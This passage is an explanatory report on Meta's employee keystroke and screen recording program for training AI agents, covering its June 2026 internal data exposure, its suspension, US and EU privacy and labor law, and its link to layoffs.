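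These studies used language models trained largely on web text, and nobody has published a similar test of a computer-use agent trained on office recordings. If Meta did train a model on MCI data, deleting the recordings would not remove what the model had memorized.

### Encryption and access rights

Encryption protects data from someone who steals a laptop or a disk, or intercepts an upload. In May, Paul and Sterling reported on an employee's analysis that found unencrypted storage. Meta disputed that finding and the rest of her conclusions. But encryption would not necessarily have prevented the June exposure, because a database normally decrypts a table for anyone who has permission to read it, and in June everyone at the company reportedly had that permission.

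Restricting access was therefore the most important protection. Bosworth had assured employees that the data would be "tightly controlled", according to Landymore in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*. The June 2 memo to staff stated more specifically that only a few engineers could access the raw data.

Bosworth told Thompson that the stored data was "quite secure" and that only a handful of people could reach it. He said the exposure happened because "one of the researchers who was working downstream with that data", meaning at a later stage of processing, had put a transformed version in the wrong place inside the company. Both of Meta's statements could therefore be true. The raw recordings may have stayed behind strict controls while every employee could open a transformed copy of their contents.

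Such a mistake is easy to make with Hive, the system that stored the tables. Facebook, now Meta, developed Hive to run database queries on very large collections of files. Each table has rows and columns, like a spreadsheet, but can contain billions of rows.

An access control list sets who may read or change each table. Suppose six engineers are on the list for the original recordings. One of them runs a query that removes blank screens and divides the rest into tasks, then saves the result as a new table in an area her whole research group uses. A new table often inherits its permissions from the area where it is saved, not from the table it came from. If hers does, and the area is open to all staff, her table is too, even though she hasn't changed any permissions and the list for the original recordings still has only six people on it.

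To prevent this, a company can attach a label such as "employee recordings" to the original table and have the system copy the label and its restrictions to every table made from the original. It can also search each night for labeled tables that more than a few people can open. Malwarebytes recommends regular audits of access rights for data like MCI's. There is no public information on whether Meta had either safeguard for MCI, but if it did, the safeguard did not prevent the exposure.

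### From June 18 to June 22

Kasriel, the vice president behind the June 2 memo, later told staff that Meta discovered the problem on Thursday, June 18. He said that the company had addressed it within four hours but that the first fix did not hold, and Meta had to restrict access further (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*).

Outlook Business reported that on Monday, June 22, a Meta engineer warned in an internal security notice that databases of MCI data were still open to everyone at the company. It is unclear whether the same engineer had found the problem on Thursday.

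Kasriel did not explain in the reported remarks why the fix failed. Engineers may have restricted access to the tables they knew about and missed other copies. Or a scheduled process may have replaced a corrected table with a new one that had the old permissions, possibly overnight, after someone had confirmed that the fix worked.

It is also unclear when the exposure began, because the public dates only show when Meta found the problem. The researcher could have saved the data hours or weeks earlier. Employees had at least four days to read the tables, unless the first fix closed them for part of that time.

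Meta kept recording for four days after learning that it had failed to protect some of the data it had collected. A source told Reuters that the software was still running on Monday afternoon, after Meta had confirmed the pause, and a spokesperson said that it would take time to stop it for everyone. The company may have believed on Thursday that the problem was solved. If it had paused collection until someone confirmed that, it would have lost a few days of data, and according to Bosworth the program already had too much data of the same kind.

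Meta graded the incident SEV 2, the third-highest of six grades. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) explains that the scale runs from 0, the most severe, to 5, a description the article corrected after publication. Ynet's *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* wrongly calls SEV 2 the second-highest level. The grade shows that Meta considered the incident fairly serious but not a top-level emergency. Meta's criteria for each grade aren't public, so it is hard to say whether the incident deserved a more severe grade.

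### What the tables held

According to WIRED, the notice referred to employee data in 45,000 Hive tables. Ynet gives 45,000 as the number of tables in Meta's database systems, in which case the figure would not reliably indicate how many were exposed. WIRED's version is closer to the original document.

Even so, the number of tables is a poor measure of the amount of data. Automatic processes often create a new table for each day or each source. A process that created one table a day for each of 200 apps would produce 12,000 in two months, some of them nearly empty. The same records could also fit in a single table. Bosworth's description of one researcher's misplaced data is compatible with 45,000 tables if an automatic process created them, although he did not mention the number in the published parts of the interview.

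Meta had promised on June 2 to reduce prompts to summaries, but internal documentation quoted by Allwork.Space described the exposed prompts as "full". This suggests that Meta had not summarized them, though they may have dated from before the change.

The source of the transcriptions is less clear. Meta had not announced that MCI would record sound. The transcriptions could be text that software read from screen images, which would fit Bosworth's description of transformed data, or meeting transcripts that employees had open on their screens.

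The documentation also listed "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)", which no published account explains. The name suggests that Meta rated how sensitive each piece of data was. If so, Meta had a way to identify sensitive material, but the material was still open to all staff.

Some reports add tax and medical records to the list. Quartz (2026) includes them based on one comment on the incident report, in which an employee wrote of having "accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer". The software could therefore have recorded such information, and it would be surprising if it had captured none from so many people. But the employee did not report seeing it in the exposed tables, and as Ticong points out, nobody has confirmed that it was there.

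### Whether anyone opened the data

About 70,000 people worked at Meta after the May layoffs, and all of them could reportedly have opened the data. The number who did is unknown. Most would have had no reason to look for the tables, and many don't use Hive in their work.

On June 22, the day of the security notice, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the company had "no indication at this time" of employees improperly opening any of the data. The investigation had barely begun when Clayton made the statement, which also doesn't rule out that employees opened the tables. A researcher who came across them during an assigned project might have read some of the data without doing anything improper.

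An angry employee offered some support for Meta's position. Rollet and Dixit reported that the employee complained in an internal group that Meta hadn't locked down the data "as originally promised", but also wrote, "I don't see any evidence of malicious access." It is unclear what evidence the employee had examined.

Meta could probably find out more. Large databases usually log each query with the name of the person or program that ran it, so investigators could search those logs for every query on the exposed tables. They would also have to look for copies, because someone can download a table and read it later without leaving any further trace in the database. They would need to check programs acting for employees too, because an internal AI assistant that can search whatever its user is allowed to open might have drawn on the tables to answer an innocent question. There is no report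 that this happened.

Bosworth said that Meta did not suspect foul play and that there had been "no breach", meaning no break-in. There is no evidence that anyone outside the company obtained the data. But for employees, exposure to coworkers could be worse than exposure to outsiders, because what an engineer wrote about her manager is more likely to matter to the manager than to a stranger.

### The privacy review

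When employees asked in April what kind of privacy review MCI had gone through, Bosworth replied that it had completed one. "Not sure 'what kind' you mean but, the usual kind?" he added, according to Platformer. In June he admitted that the implementation had fallen short of that review.

His admission partly answers the petitioners' complaint that nobody would show them a completed review, because it suggests that a review existed and set requirements that the program then failed to meet. Meta still hasn't published the review, so outsiders can't tell what those requirements were or whether meeting them would have been enough.

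A privacy review typically examines a plan. Reviewers may approve a sound design in which six engineers can read the recordings, but they can't foresee every table that a researcher will create two months later. The company therefore also has to test the working system, and keep testing it as people build on it. The public evidence doesn't show whether Meta did any such testing before June 18. On June 2, Kasriel told staff that the company remained confident in the protections it had put in place at launch.

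The exposure also gives employees less reason to trust Meta's other assurances. Meta had promised that managers couldn't see the recordings and that the company wouldn't use them in performance reviews. Employees couldn't check either promise, so they had to rely on Meta to build the system as described. There is still no evidence that Meta broke either promise on purpose. But performance data was reportedly in tables that any manager could have opened, so for a time the rule against using it depended on managers choosing not to look or not knowing where to look.

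### The suspension and the terms for a restart

Kasriel's one condition for restarting the program was that Meta first be "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls", Ticong reported. Meta would judge this for itself. In the reported remarks, Kasriel mentioned no outside audit, published test or deadline, and Meta had also expressed confidence before the exposure. A stricter condition would be, for example, that an independent team tries and fails to reach the data from an ordinary employee's account.

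He also said that Meta had "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool", Outlook Business reported. This suggests that the company was in no hurry to resume and that it intended to go on studying the data it had, which would require keeping at least some of it.

The other reported condition is that employees could choose whether to take part. Meta had indicated this by September, according to Business Standard. Bosworth had already said in the Thompson interview that Meta loosened the policy with "expanded opt-outs" a couple of weeks after the launch. "A pause, infinite pause," he said. "Whenever you don't want to have it, just press pause."

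This is difficult to reconcile with the June 2 memo, which came six weeks after the announcement and limited each pause to 30 minutes. Bosworth may have meant that employees could press the button again as often as they liked. He also said Meta could let people leave because it needed variety more than volume, whereas Kasriel's memo presented the pause as a response to staff concerns. Both reasons may have played a part, but Bosworth's makes it harder to see why the company refused opt-outs in April.

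If participation had been optional, the researcher could still have saved the data in the wrong place. But fewer employees would have been affected, and those who took part would have known they were accepting some risk.

The program was still suspended in mid-September, when its status was last publicly reported. Meta has not released any findings from its investigation or announced how long the tables were open, how many people opened them, or whether it has told the employees whose conversations were in them. The Next Web noted that Bosworth also left open what Meta would do with the recordings it had already collected, and Meta has not since announced that it has deleted them.

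## What United States and European law allows

Meta set its own terms for restarting MCI, and US law would add few restrictions. No federal statute generally bans an employer from recording activity on computers it owns. Narrower laws cover intercepted messages, notice to staff and the handling of personal data, and a company that tells its employees about the recording can comply with most of them. In the European Union, by contrast, a company needs a legal basis before it handles anyone's personal data.

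No court or regulator has publicly ruled on MCI under United States or European law, so any view of its legality depends on applying general rules to incomplete facts.

### The federal wiretap law

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA). Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, such as an email or a chat message. Offenders face up to five years in prison and may also have to pay damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

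Much of what MCI recorded probably falls outside this ban. Moving a pointer around a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't communicate anything to anyone. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California dismissed a charge over a keystroke recorder attached to an office computer, because signals passing from a keyboard to its own computer were not communications under the ECPA. Many courts also require that a message be intercepted in transit, so a screenshot of an email that arrived the day before would not count.

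The law is less clear on chat messages. If the software captures a message a second after it appears on the screen, a court might treat that as interception. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against the maker of monitoring software that allegedly copied messages almost as people sent them.

Even then, Meta could rely on consent. The ECPA permits interception if "one of the parties to the communication has given prior consent", unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The other party doesn't have to agree. Consent can be express or implied, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*. Meta could argue that employees consented when they enabled the software, or when they kept using their laptops after the company told them about it.

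This is a much lower standard than the free choice that the petitioners wanted, but it has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee had agreed to let her employer monitor sales calls. A federal appeals court held that her consent did not cover listening to a personal call. Meta told staff that Gmail was an approved app, so they had some warning about email. Meta had not announced clipboard recording, so if MCI recorded the clipboard, it would be harder to argue that staff had consented to it.

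The ECPA also lets companies that provide a communication service intercept messages when this is "a necessary incident to the rendition of [the] service" or protects their rights or property. This exception suits a company checking its mail system for viruses or stolen files. It fits MCI poorly, because delivering email doesn't require training an AI agent, and because Google, not Meta, runs Gmail and Google Chat. The employee who analyzed the log files concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its security software. If so, the exception might cover the software's security monitoring but not its new use for AI training.

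California, where Meta has its headquarters, has a stricter wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act. It generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. An outsider who emailed a Meta recruiter had no chance to consent to the recording. But the law's provision on written messages also concerns messages in transit, so a claim would face the same dispute over when the message was captured.

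### State laws that require notice

A few states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, set out in the State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), is typical in that it regulates the notice, not the monitoring itself. Delaware's requirement is in the Delaware Code under *Notice of monitoring of telephone transmissions, electronic mail and Internet usage*. *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, by Gilligan, Silver and colleagues, compares both laws with those of Connecticut and Maine.

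| State | Notice the employer must give | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted notice | Up to $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut | Notice before monitoring, and a posted notice | Similar to New York's |
| Delaware | Notice on each day of email or internet use, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |
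| Maine | Notice before monitoring starts, during job interviews and once a year | $100 to $500 per violation |

An employer in New York can meet the state's notice requirement by warning new staff that it may monitor their email and internet use "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The warning doesn't have to mention keystrokes, screen images or AI training. Meta's April announcement told employees much more, but the company would still have needed the formal notice and acknowledgment.

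The penalties are too small to influence a company of Meta's size. Three offenses under New York's employee monitoring law would cost at most $4,500. Only the state attorney general can enforce that law, so employees can't sue under it, according to the Workplace Privacy Report's *Employee Monitoring New York Establishes New Requirements for Employers* (2021).

Maine's law is the newest. It became law without the governor's signature on January 11, 2026, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance* gives its effective date as July 29, five weeks after Meta suspended MCI. The law lets employees refuse to install tracking apps on their own devices, but that wouldn't have helped Meta's staff because MCI ran on company computers.

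### California's new laws of 2026

On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes. Unions had backed a slate of nine AI bills that year and won seven, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported. None of the four laws in Xinhua's summary would prevent a program like MCI:

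- Senate Bill 947 bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.
- Senate Bill 951 adds information about AI to the notices that employers must give before certain mass layoffs.
- Assembly Bill 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.
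- Assembly Bill 1331 generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

Recording someone's clicks to teach an agent about menus doesn't involve inferring emotions, so it appears to fall outside California's Assembly Bill 1883, although that bill sounds the most relevant. The bill leaves employers free to use other surveillance tools for safety and other purposes. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives its start date as January 1, 2027, and its penalty as up to $500 per violation.

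An earlier proposal, Assembly Bill 1221, would have required employers to give workers 30 days' written notice of a new surveillance tool, including what data it would collect and why. The bill stalled in committee. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025) is dated February 2, 2026, more than two months before Meta announced MCI.

Notice laws and California's privacy act cover electronic monitoring, but they leave a large gap for MCI because none of them requires an employer to get permission before training AI on recordings it may lawfully make. Annette Bernhardt, a technology policy adviser at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that "there are literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring, which is an exaggeration given those laws.

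### The California Consumer Privacy Act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights over personal information that large businesses hold about them. Despite its name, it has fully covered employees since 2023.

The CCPA requires an employer to tell employees, at or before the time of collection, what kinds of information it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the information. Employees can ask for a copy of their information and request deletion of what the employer collected from them, subject to exceptions. The employer may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. The April memo and the question-and-answer document covered some of the required information, but no published account of them gives a retention period. Meta may have provided one in a separate privacy notice.

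The CCPA does not give employees a general right to refuse collection of their data. They can stop a business from selling it or sharing it for certain advertising, but Meta said it was using the recordings to train its own models.

Collection must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Bosworth's later comment that MCI had gathered too much similar data could count against Meta. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a business to complete a risk assessment before processing sensitive personal information, except for routine purposes such as payroll. Meta's privacy review may have included such an assessment, but the company has not published it.

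The CCPA's broad definition of sensitive information includes Social Security numbers, health information, immigration status, and the contents of a person's email unless the business is the intended recipient. Meta could say it is the intended recipient of work email, but hardly of email in an employee's personal Gmail account. Employees can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. Meta would probably argue that it wanted to learn how people use menus, not to infer anything about individual employees.

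### Whether "dissociated" data escapes the CCPA

Meta told staff that it could not look up or delete one person's recordings because it had "dissociated" the data from employees' identities. The CCPA exempts de-identified data only if the data cannot reasonably be linked to a particular person. The business must also take reasonable measures to prevent such linking, publicly commit not to re-identify the data, and bind any recipients to the same rules by contract.

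The tables exposed in June reportedly contained private conversations and performance data, so it is doubtful that all of them met this standard. The CCPA counts keystroke patterns or rhythms as biometric information when they contain identifying information, so precise typing times could be a problem even in a file without names.

Meta has a better argument about requests from individual employees. The CCPA does not require a business to re-identify data it doesn't normally keep in identifiable form. But a business can search for an employee's name in the text of its tables without re-identifying anything. If such a search would find her messages, the way Meta had organized the data would not legally exempt it from looking her up.

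The state attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce these rights, and employees can't sue over most of them. Employees can sue after some security failures involving unencrypted data, but they would have to prove that someone took or disclosed their data, not just that permissions were badly set. That might be hard to prove, because Meta said it had no indication of improper access.

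### How labor law protects the protest

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. A petition against workplace recording fits this description well. Meta could reject the petition's demands, but it could not lawfully fire or threaten employees for organizing. The Act covers most employees but excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a manager who signed took a greater legal risk than an engineer.

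The flyers had some protection too. Employers may usually ban leaflets in work areas but not in break rooms during free time, so a flyer on a vending machine is easier to defend than one in a meeting room. The rules also restrict how employers treat notices about working conditions. In one case, a judge found that an employer had broken the NLRA by telling a worker he couldn't put flyers about workplace safety on its community bulletin board. Neither side challenged that finding before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act.

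Posts on a company's internal network have weaker protection. The NLRB ruled in 2019 that employers may generally reserve their systems for business use, provided they don't single out protest. Meta would neither confirm nor deny that it deleted the post analyzing MCI's log files. If it did, the legality of the deletion would depend partly on whether it also deleted comparable posts on other subjects.

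An employee who suspects retaliation can file a charge with a regional office of the NLRB. Investigators look for evidence that links the punishment to the protest. *The Student Ambassador Workbook*, from the NLRB, teaches this with the example of a fired worker called Frank. Students consider whether the employer was unhappy with Frank's collective activity, what it did to him, and whether it did so because of that activity. If the charge succeeds, the worker usually gets their old job back and receives lost pay.

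It would be hard to prove that an employee was laid off for signing, because the company was laying off a tenth of its staff and could give many other reasons for choosing that person. Employees therefore had reason to fear signing, even though it was lawful.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' complaints about the recording software but gives them no clear right to switch it off. The law mainly protects group action, and an employee who quietly disables the software is acting alone. Even a group often loses protection if it keeps working while refusing one of the employer's instructions.

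The recording could also have interfered with the protest. Google Chat was an approved app, so the software may have captured employees discussing the petition. Employers may not spy on protected organizing, but it is unclear whether this rule covers a recorder that captures such chats along with everything else. In a 2022 memo, the NLRB's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

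### Why Meta kept the software off European computers

Meta said that MCI was for US-based staff but didn't publicly give a detailed legal reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention keystroke recording, but Meta would have had trouble meeting its conditions. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) slightly overstates the restriction in saying that EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance.

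The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is a weak basis at work because it must be freely given, and an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. Employees must also be able to withdraw consent later without being penalized. Bosworth said there was "no opt out," which would rule out consent.

Meta would struggle to claim instead that the recording was necessary for the employment contract, because its staff had done their jobs for years without it. Its most plausible basis would be "legitimate interests", which requires a company to have a lawful aim and to show that it needs the data to achieve it and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. Training an AI model can be a lawful aim, but Meta would find it harder to show that it needed the recordings, because it could have paid volunteers to record assigned tasks. Employees' rights would also weigh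 heavily against a program that captured private messages.

The GDPR also generally prohibits using sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or union membership, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate it at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot of an inbox containing a message from a hospital could easily be such a set.

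National labor laws add their own conditions. Italy restricts the purposes for which employers may install equipment that allows remote monitoring of workers. Permitted purposes include production needs, safety and protecting company property. Employers must first reach an agreement with worker representatives or get permission from the labor inspectorate. The law exempts tools employees need for their work, which would include the laptop but probably not a recorder running in the background. In Germany, a company's works council, which represents its employees, has a say over technology that can monitor them.

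Irish employees can ask what their employer collects about them and why. The Data Protection Commission, Ireland's regulator, covers keystroke logging, or "Tattleware", in part of *Data Protection in the Workplace* (2023). According to RTÉ, if someone complains, the Commission will ask to see the employer's impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's data and how the employer will reduce them.

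RTÉ also argues that a tool like MCI, if used on workers in Ireland, would "sit squarely" in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. This is less certain, because the category covers AI systems intended to evaluate workers' performance or behavior, and Meta said it was recording work to train a model and would not assess anyone. The Act might apply more clearly if a manager later used the data to evaluate workers.

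The GDPR allows far larger fines than US states do. For serious violations, a company can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be around $8 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. Regulators rarely come close to that limit.

### An email from Dublin

Meta kept the software off European laptops, but European employees could still be recorded. Meta wrote in a question-and-answer document that when someone outside the United States chats with or emails a US colleague whose laptop has the tool, "that activity would be captured," Paul and Sterling reported.

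Suppose an employee in Dublin emails a colleague in California to say that she will miss Friday's meeting because she is having an operation.

1. She writes the message on a laptop without MCI, so the software doesn't record her typing or the sentences she deletes.
2. Her colleague opens the message in Gmail, one of the approved apps. MCI takes an image of the screen, which contains her name, her address and the news about her operation.
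3. The colleague replies, "Good luck with the operation." MCI records the keystrokes, so Meta now has the health information in typed text as well.
4. Meta separates the recording from the California employee's identity. Unless it also edits the image, the Dublin employee's name is still there.

US and European law treat this email very differently:

| Issue | US federal wiretap law | GDPR, if it applies |
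|---|---|---|
| Whose consent matters? | The colleague's is enough | The colleague can't consent for her |
| Can Meta reuse the email to train AI? | Generally, if it obtained the email lawfully | Only with a legal basis and a compatible purpose |
| Does the health detail matter? | No | Yes, it needs a special exception |
| Can she have her data deleted? | The law gives her no such right | Often, unless Meta shows that it can't identify her |

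The hardest question is whether the GDPR applies, because the recording takes place in California. The regulation covers data that a company handles in the context of an EU office's activities, wherever the computers are. Meta's main European company is in Dublin and employs staff there. Lawyers could argue that this company is responsible for what happens to messages its staff have to send to US colleagues, especially since Meta told the staff that the tool would capture those messages. Meta could reply that the recording is part of only the US company's activities.

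The GDPR can also apply to a company outside the EU if it monitors people's behavior inside the EU. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, told Reuters that much could depend on whether the collection of European data counts as monitoring or is only "incidental". noyb argues that the collection is too routine to be incidental, according to The Next Web. If a Dublin engineer works with a team in California every day, the recordings could contain most of her work conversations.

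The GDPR has no general exemption for incidental processing, although The Next Web says it makes exceptions in some contexts. Once the regulation applies, a company needs a legal basis for data it captured by accident as well as for data it meant to collect.

Sardeli's other argument concerns purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Employees' chats exist for work communication, she said, and "ingesting it into an AI model is incompatible with that initial purpose". Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the purposes are related, what people could expect, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences, and the safeguards in place. Almost all of these factors favor the sender in the example. She was explaining an absence, the message concerns her health, and Meta wants to use it to build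 an agent that may do part of her job. Safeguards could have helped Meta's case, but the June exposure weakened that defense.

Deletion also works differently under the two systems. Under the GDPR, a company does not have to act on some individual requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person, but that person can provide more information to help it do so. The Dublin employee could give Meta her email address and the time she sent the message. If Meta could then find the image, it would have to deal with her request.

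### Meta's defense and the Irish regulator

Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold said the company had installed MCI only on US employees' devices and had told non-US staff about it "in the interest of transparency". He added that Meta had "carefully considered and mitigated potential privacy risks" and was committed to following the law.

The notice to foreign staff helps Meta show that it was open with them, as the GDPR requires. But telling people how their data is used doesn't provide a legal basis for using it. And because the notice went to employees, it wouldn't have reached a customer in Paris who emailed an account manager in New York.

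The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU. A DPC spokesperson told Paul and Sterling that, according to Meta, collecting data about EU staff and recording screen content were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Even if that is true, it is a weak legal defense, because the GDPR also covers data that a company collects for a secondary purpose or for no purpose.

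Johnny Ryan, who directs the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said it was "essential" for the DPC to investigate. He argued that the case concerned "every employee in every sector where they could be replaced". His argument is partly about the future of work, but the DPC can only decide whether a company followed data protection law.

The DPC had not opened a formal investigation by June 1, The Next Web reported, and there is no public sign that it has opened one since. The coverage of MCI also mentions no inquiry by a US regulator. In July, 26 employees sued Meta over how it chose people for layoffs, in a lawsuit that also mentions keystroke monitoring (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*).

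The DPC sometimes gets companies to change their plans without a formal inquiry, so the lack of one doesn't mean that it accepted Meta's explanation. In 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the DPC identified problems with it. Meta later revised the plan, and the DPC asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). Using adults' public posts, as that plan did, is much easier to justify than using private messages.

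On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that training AI on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several technology companies had planned to use messages that their AI agents could access, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The statement names no company and concerns agents that people connect to their own accounts, so it is not a finding about MCI.

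Some of its reasoning would still apply to the Dublin email. The DPC was worried about people who write to an agent's user without knowing that the agent may read their messages. Meta's European staff received a notice, but outside correspondents may not have. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a strong version of an argument Meta could also make, that work email isn't private communication. The case concerned an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work account, and the court held that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

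### Proposed changes to EU law

European governments are considering changes that could make AI training easier to justify. In September 2026, the campaign group noyb criticized a leaked draft proposal from Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit above people's fundamental rights. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). A stronger presumption in favor of AI training would help Meta establish a legal basis, but national labor laws such as Italy's could still be an obstacle.

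The European Parliament, by contrast, voted 451 to 45 in December 2025 for proposals that would restrict automated decisions about hiring and firing and give workers more say over such systems. The vote did not itself change the law. In May the European Commission told Carolan that it was considering a "Quality Jobs Act" for the end of 2026, which might cover the use of algorithms to manage workers.

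Li Andersson, who chairs the Parliament's employment committee, doubts that privacy law can deal with programs like MCI at all. She told Carolan that Meta was less interested in individual workers than in "pooling together the labor of workers to train their algorithmic systems". Meta could satisfy most privacy rules by perfectly de-identifying the data, but the resulting agent could still take over the work of the people who trained it.

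## Automation, layoffs and the employees' lawsuit

Employees feared that MCI's recordings would train agents to replace them, and that managers would use monitoring data to decide whom to dismiss. Agents could replace people even if they had learned from anonymous recordings. Managers could choose whom to dismiss without a working agent, but they would need data linked to employees' names. A table of each person's weekly keystrokes would be enough.

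The two were easy to confuse in the spring of 2026 because Meta announced the recording, the layoffs and a compulsory move into AI work within about five weeks.

### The layoffs and the "draft"

In the week that Reuters revealed MCI, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, Platformer reported. The layoffs began on May 20. Meta ended up with roughly a sixth fewer employees than the 84,900 or so it would have had if it had filled those positions and laid off nobody.

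Meta presented the cuts as part of a push for "efficiency" while it was spending heavily on AI infrastructure. The savings would cover only a small part of that spending. Even if each of the 8,000 people cost the company $500,000 a year, dismissing them would save $4 billion a year, about 3% of the $135 billion Meta was prepared to spend in 2026.

On the day of the layoffs, Meta emailed 7,000 other employees to tell them they had been selected for AI work, according to Business Insider's *Inside Meta's Effort to Draft 7,000 Workers Into Its AI Task Force* (2026). One email read, "This is a reflection of your impact." Many went to Applied AI, the engineering group Meta had set up in March. Others joined groups working on agents, including Bosworth's Agent Transformation Accelerator and a team called Agent Data and Optimization.

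Accounts of the size and date of the move differ. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) puts it at roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers in about mid-May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on May 20 that Meta had begun enlisting hundreds of people earlier that month for Applied AI, which then had around 2,000 employees. Meta probably moved people in several waves. The 7,000 figure also covers several groups, whereas the 6,500 figure covers only Applied AI.

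Employees called the move to Applied AI "the draft" because they had to accept it or leave the company. There, they wrote coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. One of them told WIRED that the unit was "literally the gulag". By June 25 Meta had reversed course and told staff in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice". Bosworth conceded that the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit to the people it had moved there.

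Zuckerberg had described this kind of assigned work when he defended MCI. The work suggests that in May 2026 Meta still needed thousands of engineers to produce training data it could not easily get elsewhere.

### Whether MCI explains the layoffs

Agents trained on MCI data almost certainly did not cause the May layoffs. Meta announced the program on April 21, 29 days before the layoffs began. In that time it would have had to install the software, collect and clean the recordings, train a model, test it and deploy it across thousands of jobs. Meta had also decided the size of the cuts within days of the announcement, when it could have collected very few recordings.

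Meta has made large job cuts before without computer-use agents. Platformer notes that the company had laid off more than 20,000 people over a year by the end of 2023, when such agents could do very little.

Other AI tools may have played some part in the layoffs. On an earnings call before them, Zuckerberg said Meta was starting to see work that once needed big teams "accomplished by a single very talented person". Coding agents make that believable for some projects, but Meta has not published figures showing which of the 8,000 jobs these agents made unnecessary.

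MCI may be connected to the layoffs mainly through Meta's plan for the coming years. Applied AI was due to build tools from the tracking data, so some of the employees who kept their jobs would be working with recordings of their colleagues, a few of whom had just been dismissed.

### Two predictions from Meta's leaders

Bosworth's April memo described a company in which agents do most of the work and employees supervise them. Zuckerberg has said that people will matter more. These predictions could both come true. If one engineer with a set of agents completes a project that used to take ten engineers, that engineer matters more, but the other nine need another project.

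Zuckerberg's statement is therefore reassuring about the importance of the people who remain, but he didn't say how many there will be. Rumors of much bigger cuts were rampant among the employees Platformer spoke to.

### From recordings to replacement

Recordings can lead to job losses only if an agent learns to do whole tasks reliably at a low enough cost and the company responds by cutting jobs instead of producing more.

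By September 2026, the best agents could complete most of the work in long desktop tasks. But employees also decide which tasks to do and settle disagreements about them, often in conversations that a screen recorder doesn't capture. MCI did record a lot of written discussion because Gmail and Google Chat were approved apps.

In their complaint, dismissed employees also describe "second brain" agents at Meta that use a person's messages and documents to replicate that person's output, according to Finet's *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*. If the description is accurate, Meta was already trying to imitate more than how employees use menus. It is unclear how well these agents worked.

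Programming provides the clearest evidence that AI can take over a large part of a skilled job. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, Platformer reported. But writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI takes over three-quarters of that, it frees 22.5% of the week, minus the time spent checking the results.

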